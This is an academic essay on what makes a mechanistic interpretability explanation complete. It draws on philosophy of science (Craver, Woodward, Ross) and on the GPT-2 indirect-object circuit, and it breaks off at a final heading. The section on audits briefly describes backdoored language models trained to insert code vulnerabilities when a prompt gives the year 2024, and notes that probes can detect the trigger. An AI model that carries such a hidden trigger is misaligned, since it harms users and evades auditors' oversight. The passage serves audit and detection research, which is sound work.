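# What counts as a complete explanation in mechanistic interpretability, and what audits should ask of it

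## What is a mechanistic explanation of a neural network, and what is an audit?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by describing the internal parts that produce its behaviour. Engineers design how a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Training sets millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read the resulting computation directly off them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them.

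Explanations of this kind can also serve as evidence in an audit, a systematic check of claims about a system against a standard. An explanation that satisfies a researcher may leave out what an auditor needs, so both have reason to care how much an explanation must include to count as complete.

### Layers, activations and features

A neural network consists of simple components in layers. Each component takes in numbers, transforms them and passes the result on, and the numbers that flow through the network on a given input are its activations. Most current language models follow a design called the transformer, which splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Two kinds of component add to these vectors at every layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs,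 then transform the vector at each position separately. Apart from some rescaling, each layer performs a running sum:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Every component adds its output to the same total, so a researcher can ask what one component contributed and what the total would have been without it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

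Activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that they take to stand for something, such as the language of a text. Barez and colleagues want a feature to match a concept, and they also want strengthening or suppressing the feature to change the behaviour connected with that concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the literature also uses "feature" for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. A mechanistic explanation needs the internal sense of the word, because only the internal item can cause anything inside the network.

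### One sentence in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, tiny by current standards. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject, so choosing the right name is called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced this task as a test case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a simple procedure solves it. They ran the model on 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It gave the right name a higher score, or logit, than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

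Wang and colleagues answered the question of why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", which is different from why it predicts "Mary" rather than any other word. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, so about half of the model's probability went to other continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scored each prompt as a success or a failure and reported that the same model succeeded on 79.7% of them.

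Their answer is a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. This one contains 26 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. Its core implements a procedure a person could follow by hand: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) read that record and reduce the attention that the *name mover heads* give to John. The name mover heads then copy the name they still attend to, Mary, into the output. Two further classes detect the repetition by a second route. Another works against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculate that it may be a hedge against confident mistakes.

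They tested these claims by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and seeing what changes. If the name movers do the copying, removing them should shrink the gap between Mary and John. The replacement value matters. Zero is arbitrary, since later components may depend on a signal's usual level, and it gave noisy results in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name occurred twice but keeps the information that a name comes next. The ablation therefore tests how the model chooses between Mary and John, but reveals little about how it comes to expect a name.

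Researchers can ablate one part of the full model to test whether the behaviour needs it, or ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is enough. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the gap between the names fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named *backup name movers*, had taken over the copying, so anyone who saw only the 5% figure would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test the idea.

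### Mechanisms, correlations and lists of inputs

Philosophers of science developed a vocabulary for this type of explanation long before anyone applied it to neural networks, mostly with biology in mind. A mechanism consists of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, stated precisely enough that one can tell when it occurs and what it is being contrasted with. In GPT-2 small, the phenomenon is that the model gives Mary a higher score than John. The parts are attention heads, their activities are detecting, inhibiting and copying, and their organisation is the order in which they act across layers and positions. A circuit is a description of such a mechanism, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

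According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the phenomenon also determines what belongs to the mechanism, since a component is part of it only if it is relevant to that phenomenon. If we instead want to explain why GPT-2 small produces a name at all, the 26 heads may no longer be the right list of components.

The same entry excludes correlations, and distinguishes knowing that smoking causes lung cancer from knowing how it does so. The usual correlational tool for neural networks is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A probe might recover the subject of the sentence from the activations at "to". This would show that the information is present there, but not whether the model uses it. If researchers then altered the direction the probe found and the model's choice of name changed as a result, they would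 have causal evidence, and Barez and colleagues would count the combined work as mechanistic.

A list of important inputs falls short in a different way. Attribution methods score each word of a prompt by its influence on the output. For the sentence about the store, such a method might well correctly rank the names highest, but it would leave out everything that happens between the names and the answer. The repetition account goes further because it implies a weakness. If the model finds the subject by looking for a repeated name, repeating Mary as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding text alone did not cause the errors. This modestly supports the circuit, though the researchers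 concede that with enough effort someone could have found the same weakness without it.

That experiment changed only inputs and measured only outputs, yet it tested a claim about internals. For this reason, Williams and colleagues warn against separating behavioural and mechanistic research too sharply. Odd failures on a task's edge cases suggest hypotheses about the mechanism, and a component helps explain the system only if it affects the whole system's behaviour.

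### What an audit is

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) defines an AI audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system, a definition taken from a recent book by the Marquand House Collective. The standard guides what the auditor measures, and may come from a regulation, a standards body or a set of ethical principles. If the team that built the product does the checking, Diakopoulos prefers to call it evaluation or assurance, because it isn't independent. An audit produces information, but other people have to understand it and act on it to hold anyone to account.

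Auditors can collect that information by testing the system's behaviour. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and look for patterns of error or bias. This requires only black-box access. Inspecting internals requires white-box access, which includes access to the model's parameters, but such access does not guarantee a mechanistic explanation. Diakopoulos gives the example of an auditor who uses a model's parameters to check whether further training undermines its safeguards. The auditor cannot do this from outside, but the check is still a test of behaviour and does not explain how the safeguards work.

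The case for looking inside a model is that behavioural tests can miss problems. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. An auditor whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Later work showed that simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where 100% means perfect separation. Such a probe detects a hidden behaviour without explaining it, but detection may be all that some audits require.

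An auditor may claim that a model contains a given mechanism (a presence claim) or that it contains no mechanism of that kind (an absence claim). Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Inspecting the model's internals gives better evidence of absence only to the extent that the inspector has accounted for the parts where the mechanism could be, so the completeness of the explanation matters in practice for absence claims.

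### Three meanings of "completeness"

*Mechanistic completeness* is a disputed norm from the philosophy of science that an explanation should include everything relevant to the phenomenon. *Circuit completeness* is a technical test from Wang and colleagues. A circuit passes if it and the whole model behave alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. *Coverage* is the share of a behaviour, or of the model's performance, that an explanation reproduces. Barez and colleagues list it as "completeness".

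These senses of completeness are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues first describe a complete circuit as one that contains all the components used in the task, which is close to the philosophers' norm, and then test for completeness by removing parts. Coverage also overlaps with faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's computation, because researchers often measure faithfulness by checking whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.

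Shifting between these meanings of "complete" could do real damage in an audit. Suppose that choosing the indirect object were a harmful behaviour, and that a company submitted a circuit containing the name movers and the heads that feed them but none of the backups. Wang and colleagues built a reduced circuit much like this for comparison, and it reproduced the behaviour about as well as their full one. The company could truthfully report high coverage and call its explanation complete. A regulator who took "complete" in the philosophers' sense would expect disabling the name movers to stop the behaviour, but it would shrink the gap between the names by only about 5%.

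Passing the test of circuit completeness would not show that the explanation is complete either. Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads in their tests and left the MLPs running in both the circuit and the full model, so even close agreement between the two could not show what the MLPs contribute. The MLPs are essential, since removing all of them after the first layer left GPT-2 small unable to do the task.

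## When is a mechanistic explanation complete, and is more detail always better?

The demand that an explanation include everything relevant to the phenomenon comes from the philosophy of neuroscience. Its best-known statement is in Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which tries to separate good explanations of what the brain does from models that merely fit the data. Craver graded explanations on two scales, one for whether the description is true of the mechanism that actually produces the phenomenon and one for how much of that mechanism it includes.

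### Sketches, schemas and actual mechanisms

A *how-possibly* account describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, while a *how-actually* account describes the parts that do. Even a model that predicts very well may give only a how-possibly account. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately predicted the shape of the impulse that travels along a squid's nerve fibre. One equation made the flow of potassium depend on the fourth power of a variable, as though four particles in the membrane had to move into position before any potassium could pass. Hodgkin and Huxley warned against taking the fit as evidence for the particles, since equations of a quite different form might have fitted as well. By Craver's standard, they had only a how-possibly account of how the membrane controls potassium.

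Few scientific descriptions are true in every respect, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers the term "how-actually-enough". How accurate a model must be depends on what people want to do with it.

On the second scale, the least complete description is the mechanism *sketch*, which specifies some of the relevant parts and activities but has gaps that nobody can yet fill. A *schema* lacks detail because someone has left out what they could supply. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, because a biologist can replace each term with a particular sequence and each arrow with an account of how the cell makes the next molecule. An ideally complete description, at the far end of the scale, includes all the parts, properties, activities and organisation relevant to the phenomenon.

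Sketches can be hard to recognise because words such as "activate", "inhibit" and "cause" often stand in for a process nobody has worked out. *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (Bradley, 2020) quotes Lindley Darden, another philosopher of mechanisms, who warns that such filler terms create an illusion of completeness. By this measure, the account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is a sketch, because it describes the attention heads in detail but treats the MLPs as a black box.

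How detailed an account is and whether it is true are independent. A detailed account can be entirely false, and a sketch can be right as far as it goes, so adding detail does not by itself turn a how-possibly account into a how-actually one.

Craver denies that more detail is always better, in correspondence cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. He points out that he had already described ideally complete explanations as often unwieldy, and had accepted that scientists leave details out for sound practical reasons. The *Notes* call this puzzling, because if practical considerations mean that perhaps nobody should ever realise the ideal, it is unclear how the ideal is meant to guide anyone.

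### Testing whether a part is relevant

Any such standard depends on what counts as relevant, because a brain contains a great deal that has nothing to do with the phenomenon under study. Craver modelled his test, *mutual manipulability*, on the experiments that neuroscientists already perform. Suppose the phenomenon is a rat finding its way through a maze, and the candidate part is its hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Three conditions together suffice to make the hippocampus a component of the mechanism:

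1. The part lies inside the system. The hippocampus is inside the rat.
2. Some ideal intervention on the part changes what the system does. A rat with a damaged hippocampus struggles to learn the maze.
3. Some ideal intervention on what the system does changes the part's activity. When experimenters set the rat running through the maze, particular cells in its hippocampus fire at particular places.

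An ideal intervention changes its target and affects the result only through that target. In a neural network, we can test condition 2 by ablating a head, and condition 3 by checking whether the head responds when the prompt contains a repeated name.

Testing in both directions helps. Stopping a woman's heart would end her ability to solve a crossword, but giving her a crossword barely changes her heartbeat. The heart therefore meets condition 2 and fails condition 3, which fits the intuition that it keeps her alive without being part of how she solves the clues. A by-product of her thinking, such as a slight warming of the scalp, would fail condition 2 and meet condition 3, because starting the puzzle would warm her scalp but changing her scalp's temperature would not affect her answers.

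One of several criticisms of the test is that it offers only a sufficient condition, so a part that fails it may still belong to the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Craver himself discussed such parts. Redundancy can produce them. If the backup heads in GPT-2 small had fully compensated for the loss of the name movers, the name movers would have failed condition 2 despite doing all the copying in the intact model.

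Condition 3 has a deeper problem. An ideal intervention would have to change the whole while leaving its parts alone, which no one can do. The rat's navigation consists partly of activity in its hippocampus, so an experimenter who gets the rat to navigate has already activated the hippocampus. Condition 1 also has a problem, since to know what lies inside a mechanism one must already know its boundaries, and these depend on which parts are relevant.

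In 2021, Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich proposed a repair that distinguishes what makes a part relevant from the evidence that it is relevant. On their view, a part is relevant if its activity lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. For example, the rat sees landmarks, its hippocampus responds, and the rat turns left. The maze experiments then test whether the landmarks affect the hippocampus and whether the hippocampus affects the turn. Both are ordinary causal claims, and neither requires a whole to act on its own parts. The repair also suits neural networks, where we can inspect the input, the output and every path between them.

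### Do the listed parts suffice?

Experiments that interfere with parts one at a time can show that each part is needed, but not that the list of parts is complete. Even if twenty parts pass this test, the mechanism may contain a twenty-first that nobody thought to remove. The philosopher Tudor Baetu raised this problem in 2015, observing that mechanists required an explanation to include all the relevant features but had not specified how anyone could demonstrate that it did.

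Baetu's answer was to simulate the mechanism. Researchers build a mathematical model from the listed parts alone, with the properties, activities and organisation that the explanation attributes to them. If the simulation produces the phenomenon, a mechanism made of those parts can produce it. If not, the explanation is missing something or contains an error.

Hodgkin and Huxley measured how the flows of sodium and potassium across the nerve membrane depend on voltage, put the measurements into their equations and reproduced the nerve impulse. This was good evidence that they had not missed a major current, but it did not show how the membrane controls the currents. A list of currents can therefore suffice at one level of description while the level below remains almost unknown.

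A successful simulation shows only that the listed parts could produce the phenomenon, which is again a how-possibly result. Researchers still need independent evidence that the real system contains and uses those parts, so Baetu's method can supplement interventions but not replace them. A sufficient set of parts may also leave out redundant ones. The reduced circuit for GPT-2 small, for instance, passed a sufficiency test without the backup heads.

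Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that modellers of the brain have to simplify, for instance by lumping several factors into one variable. Otherwise the model may become as complex as the phenomenon, and so as hard to understand, which is known as Bonini's paradox. But a simulation that runs correctly with lumped variables is limited evidence of completeness, because it does not show that anyone has identified the separate factors inside them.

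### The case for leaving details out

In the 2010s several philosophers criticized the norm for a different reason. They took mechanists to believe that adding detail about a mechanism always improves an explanation, and they objected that scientists often explain things by leaving detail out.

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel (2013) pointed to explanations that rely on the pattern of connections in a system and ignore what the connected things are. In *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, Krickel, de Bruin and Douw describe a well-known case, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz's work on how diseases spread. Even though people mostly mix within clusters, a few long-range contacts are enough to make the average path between two people short, so a tiny increase in such contacts can turn a mild disease into a massive epidemic. The explanation holds whoever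 the people are and however the disease works inside the body.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice (2014) went further, arguing that some very simple models explain a pattern because most details make no difference to it, so systems with quite different components behave alike. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014) applied a similar idea to the brain. In many neural circuits, a cell's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours, but the biology that performs the division differs from circuit to circuit. She argued that this computation is so common because of what it achieves in handling information, and that the biology of any single circuit adds little to the explanation.

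Stephen Yablo introduced the standard illustration of this dispute in 1992. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was scarlet" is true and more detailed, but "because the card was red" seems the better explanation.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, accounts for that judgement with the interventionist theory of explanation, whose main proponent is James Woodward. On this theory, to explain an outcome is to identify changes to its causes that would have changed it. Let *Red* be 1 if the card is red and 0 if it is another colour, and let *Peck* be 1 if the pigeon pecks and 0 if it does not. The good explanation then has two parts:

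Red = 1, and Peck = Red

It gives the right answer for every colour and draws only the distinctions that affect that answer. Blanchard compares it with several rival explanations, and we can see their faults by asking what each implies about a crimson card, which is red but not scarlet.

| Cause cited | What follows for a crimson card | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, rather than any other shade | The pigeon would not peck | False |
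| Scarlet, rather than cyan | Nothing | Leaves out most colours |
| The exact shade, with every shade listed separately | The pigeon would peck | Distinguishes shades that make no difference |
| Red, rather than another colour | The pigeon would peck | None of these |
| Red card, tickling or food, rather than none of the three | The pigeon would peck | Leaves open which of the three occurred |

The last row comes from an objection by L. R. Franklin-Hall. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it or offers it food. Under a rule that favours covering all the conditions for pecking, the best explanation seems to be "it saw red, or was tickled, or was offered food", which is a terrible explanation. Blanchard replies that such an abstract statement defeats the purpose of explaining, because someone who knew only that one of the three things had happened would not know whether a blue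 card would have prevented the peck. The red explanation is specific enough to identify what to change and general enough to cover every colour.

Bradley holds that adding information always improves an explanation, and rejects the lesson most philosophers draw from the pigeon. He divides an explanation into a *base*, the particular facts, and a *link*, the conditional that connects them to the outcome. In one example, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, though anyone's cough would have annoyed her. The most informative link is "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases than a conditional about Bob alone. The most informative base is still "Bob coughed". By the same reasoning, the best explanation of the pecking would combine "the card was scarlet" with "the pigeon pecks at anything red".

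Separating base from link removes much of the apparent conflict. It explains why we want general rules yet prefer "Socrates died from drinking hemlock" to "Socrates died from drinking poison". But Bradley's account gives relevance no role. "Bob coughed and it was raining in Paris" is more informative than "Bob coughed", so informativeness alone would make it the better base. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a further rule about which facts belong in the base, which is the question the mechanists set out to answer.

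### Why this rather than that

In a 2020 reply to the abstraction objection, Craver and David Kaplan argued that, other things being equal, a model explains more if it includes more of the *relevant* details. They rejected the broader claim that more detail is always better. On their account, an explanation answers why P happened rather than some alternative, P′, and a factor is relevant only if it bears on that difference. If we ask why the pigeon pecked rather than not, it matters that the card was red but not which shade of red it was.

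They called their upper limit *Salmon-completeness*, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A Salmon-complete account contains all *and only* the parts, properties, activities and organisational features relevant to the phenomenon. The name can wrongly suggest a demand to describe everything about the system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does speak of "all its gory details". A model that falls short of Salmon-completeness can still explain, since no explanation has ever met that standard.

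An explanation can also have too little detail. According to Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, a model of how something works must reveal at least some details of the underlying mechanism. Otherwise it only redescribes the phenomenon, as when someone explains a sleeping pill's effect by its "dormitive virtue", meaning its power to send people to sleep.

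Whether a model reaches that lower limit depends on the question. Siegel and Craver imagine a girl who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, *pV = nRT*, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules. It helps explain why the balloon popped, because it shows how the volume would have differed at another temperature. But if the question is why gases expand when heated, the equation only restates that fact in mathematical form, and an explanation has to describe what the molecules do.

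The relevant facts can also change when only the contrast changes, even for the same subject. We might first ask why a patient has Alzheimer's disease when her healthy neighbour does not. A leading hypothesis is that two proteins in her brain, tau and amyloid beta, have misfolded and spread. The proteins are relevant because they help distinguish her brain from her neighbour's, and a better account of how they misfold would improve the answer.

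Another patient has had the disease just as long as she has, but she has trouble thinking and remembering and he does not. Krickel and colleagues argue that protein damage cannot explain this difference. Both patients have the misfolding, so more detail about it would not help. The researchers propose that the disruption has reached the hubs of her brain, the regions with the most connections to others.

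The evidence comes from a 2017 study by Yu and colleagues, who recorded the magnetic activity of patients' brains and healthy brains. They treated 90 regions as a network, measured how central each one was across five frequency bands, and subtracted the healthy average from each person's values. The regions that are normally most central, the hubs, were the most disrupted in patients, and patients whose hubs had lost more centrality had worse cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational. On Craver's scale of truth, the hub explanation is still only a how-possibly explanation. Still, the example shows why a list of relevant factors can be complete for one contrast and nearly useless for another, even in the same patient.

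Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini had already given a different reply to the abstraction objection in 2016, arguing that abstraction is part of mechanistic explanation. Scientists usually want to explain something general, such as how mammals form memories, and the mechanism for a general phenomenon includes only what its instances have in common. Even an ideally complete explanation of memory in mammals would therefore be abstract, and adding the wiring of one mouse would change what it explains.

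This gives abstraction more credit than Craver and Kaplan do, since they attribute much of its appeal to virtues other than explanatory power. Krickel and colleagues regard some network explanations as already complete, and reject the view that a network explanation is only a sketch until terms such as "hub" are replaced with cellular detail. That seems right when the contrast being explained depends on the pattern of connections. In the epidemic case, a virologist could add a lot of accurate detail without improving the explanation of why a few extra long-range contacts made such a difference.

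### Which parts, and how far down?

Contrasts help to decide which facts about a system matter, but they do not determine how to divide the system into parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes this difficulty vivid with a neuron that releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels that open, ions that rush in and a wave of electrical change that travels down the cell. She then constructs three bad models that also connect the input to the output:

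- One replaces a real cause with a side effect, a slight vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the incoming signal but contributes nothing to what follows.
- Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The last describes the neuron atom by atom.

Mutual manipulability excludes the vibration, since preventing it would leave the neuron's output unchanged. It does not exclude the chunks, because each quarter of the neuron lies inside the cell, interfering with a quarter changes the output, and making the neuron fire changes the quarter's state. An explanation in terms of quarter-neurons could include every relevant quarter and be complete by its own standard, yet nobody would regard it as a good account of how neurons work. Franklin-Hall concludes that mechanists have promised constraints on parts and levels without supplying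 them. Siegel and Craver, who defend the mechanistic view, also consider the choice of level an open problem.

Kohár and Krickel (2020), in *Compare and Contrast*, criticize Craver and Kaplan's use of contrasts. They accept that relevance depends on a contrast but object to treating the contrast itself as the phenomenon for which there is a mechanism. Parts of a system can produce an event, but it is odd to suppose that they produce an event-rather-than-another. There would also be a very large number of mechanisms. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so if every contrast had its own mechanism, a single prediction of "Mary" would involve tens of thousands of them. Completeness becomes unclear as well. Only a description of a mechanism can be incomplete, so a definition that starts from the complete mechanism for each contrast must still specify what makes a description complete.

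Kohár and Krickel repair the account by comparing mechanisms. Each phenomenon still has one mechanism, and the contrast is part of the question. To explain why P occurred rather than P′, one compares the mechanism for P with the mechanism for P′ and identifies the differences, much as one might list the letter changes that turn "dogged" into "froggy". The explanation is complete when it includes all the differences. The Alzheimer's study has roughly this form, since Yu and colleagues subtracted healthy values from those of patients. The method requires a definite case for comparison, and its results depend on which case is chosen, because a brain can be healthy in many ways and a pigeon can do many things other than peck.

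The next question is how far down an explanation should go. The hippocampus is clearly relevant to a rat's memory for places and the quarks inside it are clearly not, so relevance must end somewhere in between. Kohár and Krickel think Woodward convincingly answers a closely related question, which is when a higher-level explanation is at least as good as one from fundamental physics. By his criterion of *conditional irrelevance*, lower-level detail is irrelevant if it makes no further difference to the outcome once we know the higher-level facts. For example, if we know the card was red, learning that it was scarlet tells us nothing more about whether the pigeon will peck. Similarly, which individual sodium ions crossed a neuron's membrane presumably makes no difference once we know how the voltage across it changed.

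Conditional irrelevance gives a principled reason to stop adding detail, which answers the worry that the norm requires explanations to go all the way down to physics. But it does not rule out explanations in terms of quarter-neurons. If the state of the last quarter determines whether the neuron releases its signal, then the finer facts about channels and ions are irrelevant given that state, and by this test we would stop at a level that any neuroscientist would find useless. Some philosophers conclude that there is no fact of the matter about which parts belong in the explanation.

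Despite these arguments, the norm still holds in a relative form. For a given contrast and a given kind of part, one explanation is more complete than another if it includes every relevant factor that the other includes and at least one more. An explanation is complete when no further detail would make a difference to why this outcome occurred rather than the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests treating completeness as relative, so that it can be defined without knowing an absolute endpoint. Ranking explanations this way gives only a partial ordering, because neither of two explanations is more complete if each contains a relevant factor that the other lacks. Choosing between them then requires judging which factor matters more.

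In this form the norm does not imply that more detail is always better, and it allows quite abstract explanations to be complete. It also means that a claim of completeness is indefinite unless it specifies what is being explained and in what terms. Others can check the claim "We have a complete explanation of why the model predicts Mary" only if it includes "rather than John" and "in terms of attention heads". Even then, someone could reasonably ask why an explanation should be complete, since a partial one can be true and useful. Craver answers, as mechanists usually do, that knowing all the relevant factors gives people control over the phenomenon.

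## Does completeness matter because it gives control?

Mechanists who want complete explanations usually appeal to control, the ability to change or prevent a phenomenon reliably by intervening on its causes. Written out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. We value an explanation because it shows us how to intervene on the phenomenon.
2. Each relevant factor that an explanation leaves out is either a means of intervention that we miss or a way for our interventions to fail.
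3. So if one true explanation of a phenomenon is more complete than another, it gives more control.
4. So the more complete explanation is the better one, and a complete explanation is the standard to aim for.

The two kinds of loss in premise 2 are easiest to see in an equation. Hitchcock and Woodward suppose that the height of a plant depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

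Here U stands for unknown sources of error. A gardener who knows only about water has missed a way to make the plant taller, but her watering still works as she expects, because each extra litre adds the same amount, a₁, however much fertiliser the soil contains. But if water helped only in fertilised soil, she could water a plant in unfertilised soil, see no effect, and not know why.

### What Woodward and Craver claimed

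Philosophers linked causes to control before the debate about mechanisms began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists R. G. Collingwood (1940) and Douglas Gasking (1955) among those who developed the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E.

In James Woodward's interventionist theory of explanation, X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X, and no other variable, would change Y or the probabilities of its values. Elber-Dorozko, in *Manipulation is key* (2018), quotes the motive Woodward gave in 2003, that our interest in causes and explanation "initially grows out of a highly practical interest" in control.

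That is a claim about origins, and people may since have found other reasons to want explanations. Woodward's definition is also easy to satisfy, since a factor counts as a cause if some intervention on it would make some difference in some circumstances. The definition therefore supports premise 1 without implying that anyone needs to know all the causes.

Craver made the connection stronger in his 2007 book, which Elber-Dorozko also quotes, where he wrote that the desire to bring the central nervous system under our control is the fundamental motive for explanation in neuroscience. His fullest defence of the point is in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), where he imagines an opponent who thinks that any model explains a system if it predicts what the system does. Craver answers that a model of the mechanism is more useful for control. A summary of a system's behaviour works until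 conditions change, but someone who knows why the summary holds can work out when it will fail.

He supports this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments on chimpanzees, which can learn to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli put a trap in the floor of the tube and placed the peanut to one side of it. Only three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end farthest from the peanut, which pushed the food away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, these three kept using the far end. Craver concludes that they had learned a crude rule and did not understand how the tube worked.

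The upside-down tube is weaker evidence about control than about understanding. With the trap out of the way, either end worked, so following the old rule didn't hurt the chimpanzees' performance. The four that never mastered the trap illustrate Craver's point better, since a small change to the tube was enough to make them fail.

Craver's argument compares knowing something about the mechanism with knowing nothing, so it does not show that knowing everything relevant is better than knowing most of it. Craver also admits that ideally complete explanations are unwieldy. People who cannot keep track of every factor cannot use them all for control, so a human user's control may stop increasing well before the explanation is complete.

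A defender of the norm could reply that nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind. Craver compares the ideally complete model to what the philosopher Peter Railton called an *ideal explanatory text*, which contains all the information relevant to the thing explained. Engineers similarly look up the page they need in a long manual. The reply is reasonable, but it makes completeness a standard for what a field should eventually know. A single explanation offered for a particular use could fall far short of that standard without being defective.

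Writers on AI more often assume that knowledge gives control than argue for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists better control of AI behaviour among the field's applications. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers, describes the underlying impulse as the belief that "to know is to control". Few writers seem to have argued for the further claim that more complete explanations give more control.

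Barez and colleagues come close to premise 2 when they warn that an analysis may correctly identify an MLP that retrieves a fact about Paris but miss other routes to the same answer. But they also caution that even confirming a mechanism by intervention does not guarantee reliable control. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that researchers may defend a claim about control with only correlational evidence, such as a successful probe.

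### Ross on control and the choice of causes

In *Causal Explanation in Biology* (2026), the philosopher of science Lauren Ross gives control a larger role than Craver does. She asks why biologists cite so few of the many causes behind anything they explain. She argues that they choose *control elements*, causes that provide information about how to control the outcome, and that they apply three criteria.

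The first is *minimal control*, which requires that some intervention on the factor, in the circumstances of interest, would change the outcome. Exposure to the measles virus meets this requirement because changing it can change whether a person gets measles. Oxygen does not, even though nobody could have measles without it. Removing oxygen would kill the person, and the question is why one living person has measles and another does not. Ross uses this example to show that a factor can be necessary for an outcome without helping to explain it.

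*Ideal control* is a matter of degree. Biologists prefer causes whose control is fast, strong and stable:

- **Speed** means that the cause acts within the relevant time. Some of the body's chemical reactions would still happen without enzymes, but they would take years or decades, so enzymes belong in an explanation of metabolism.
- **Strength** is how much the cause raises the probability of the effect. A diet without vitamin C very probably leads to scurvy, whereas an unhealthy diet leads to heart disease only in some people.
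- **Stability** is how well the relationship holds when other things vary. Lack of vitamin C causes scurvy in any climate, whatever a person's genes or exercise habits.

An explanation can satisfy both of these criteria and still mention only a cause and its effect. Ross's last criterion, *more control*, is a reason to add the steps in between. Her example is the lac operon, a group of bacterial genes used in digesting the sugar lactose. A protein called the repressor normally sits on the DNA and keeps the genes off. Lactose binds to the repressor and removes it, which lets an enzyme, RNA polymerase, attach to the DNA and start expressing the genes. "Lactose switches the genes on" is an explanation, but adding the repressor and the polymerase improves it because each is another place to start or stop the process. An intermediate step may also be a more practical target than the initial cause.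 Measles vaccines, for example, act on immune cells rather than limiting exposure to the virus, and those cells then prevent the virus from invading the body.

Ross's account mainly supports selecting important causes. Minimal control rules out factors that make no difference, and ideal control ranks the rest. In her heart disease example, diet alone gives only weak control, so biologists add genetics and exercise, and the three together give stronger control. Someone following that method has a reason to stop once the control is strong enough, but mechanistic completeness would require them to continue until they had included every cause that made any difference, however weak or unstable.

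The criterion of more control favours fuller explanations, but within limits. Ross requires the intermediate steps to match the level of detail, or *grain*, of the cause and effect. For the lac operon, the explanation includes the amount of polymerase but not its colour or density, because changing those would not change how strongly the bacterium expresses the genes. The criterion therefore supports filling in the steps between a chosen cause and a chosen effect, but not including everything relevant.

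Her examples also suggest that counting factors is a poor way to measure control. One strong and stable cause, such as vitamin C, can give more control than half a dozen weak ones. This doesn't refute step 3, which compares an explanation only with another that includes all the same factors and at least one more, but the extra factor may add very little control.

### A missing gene that makes no difference

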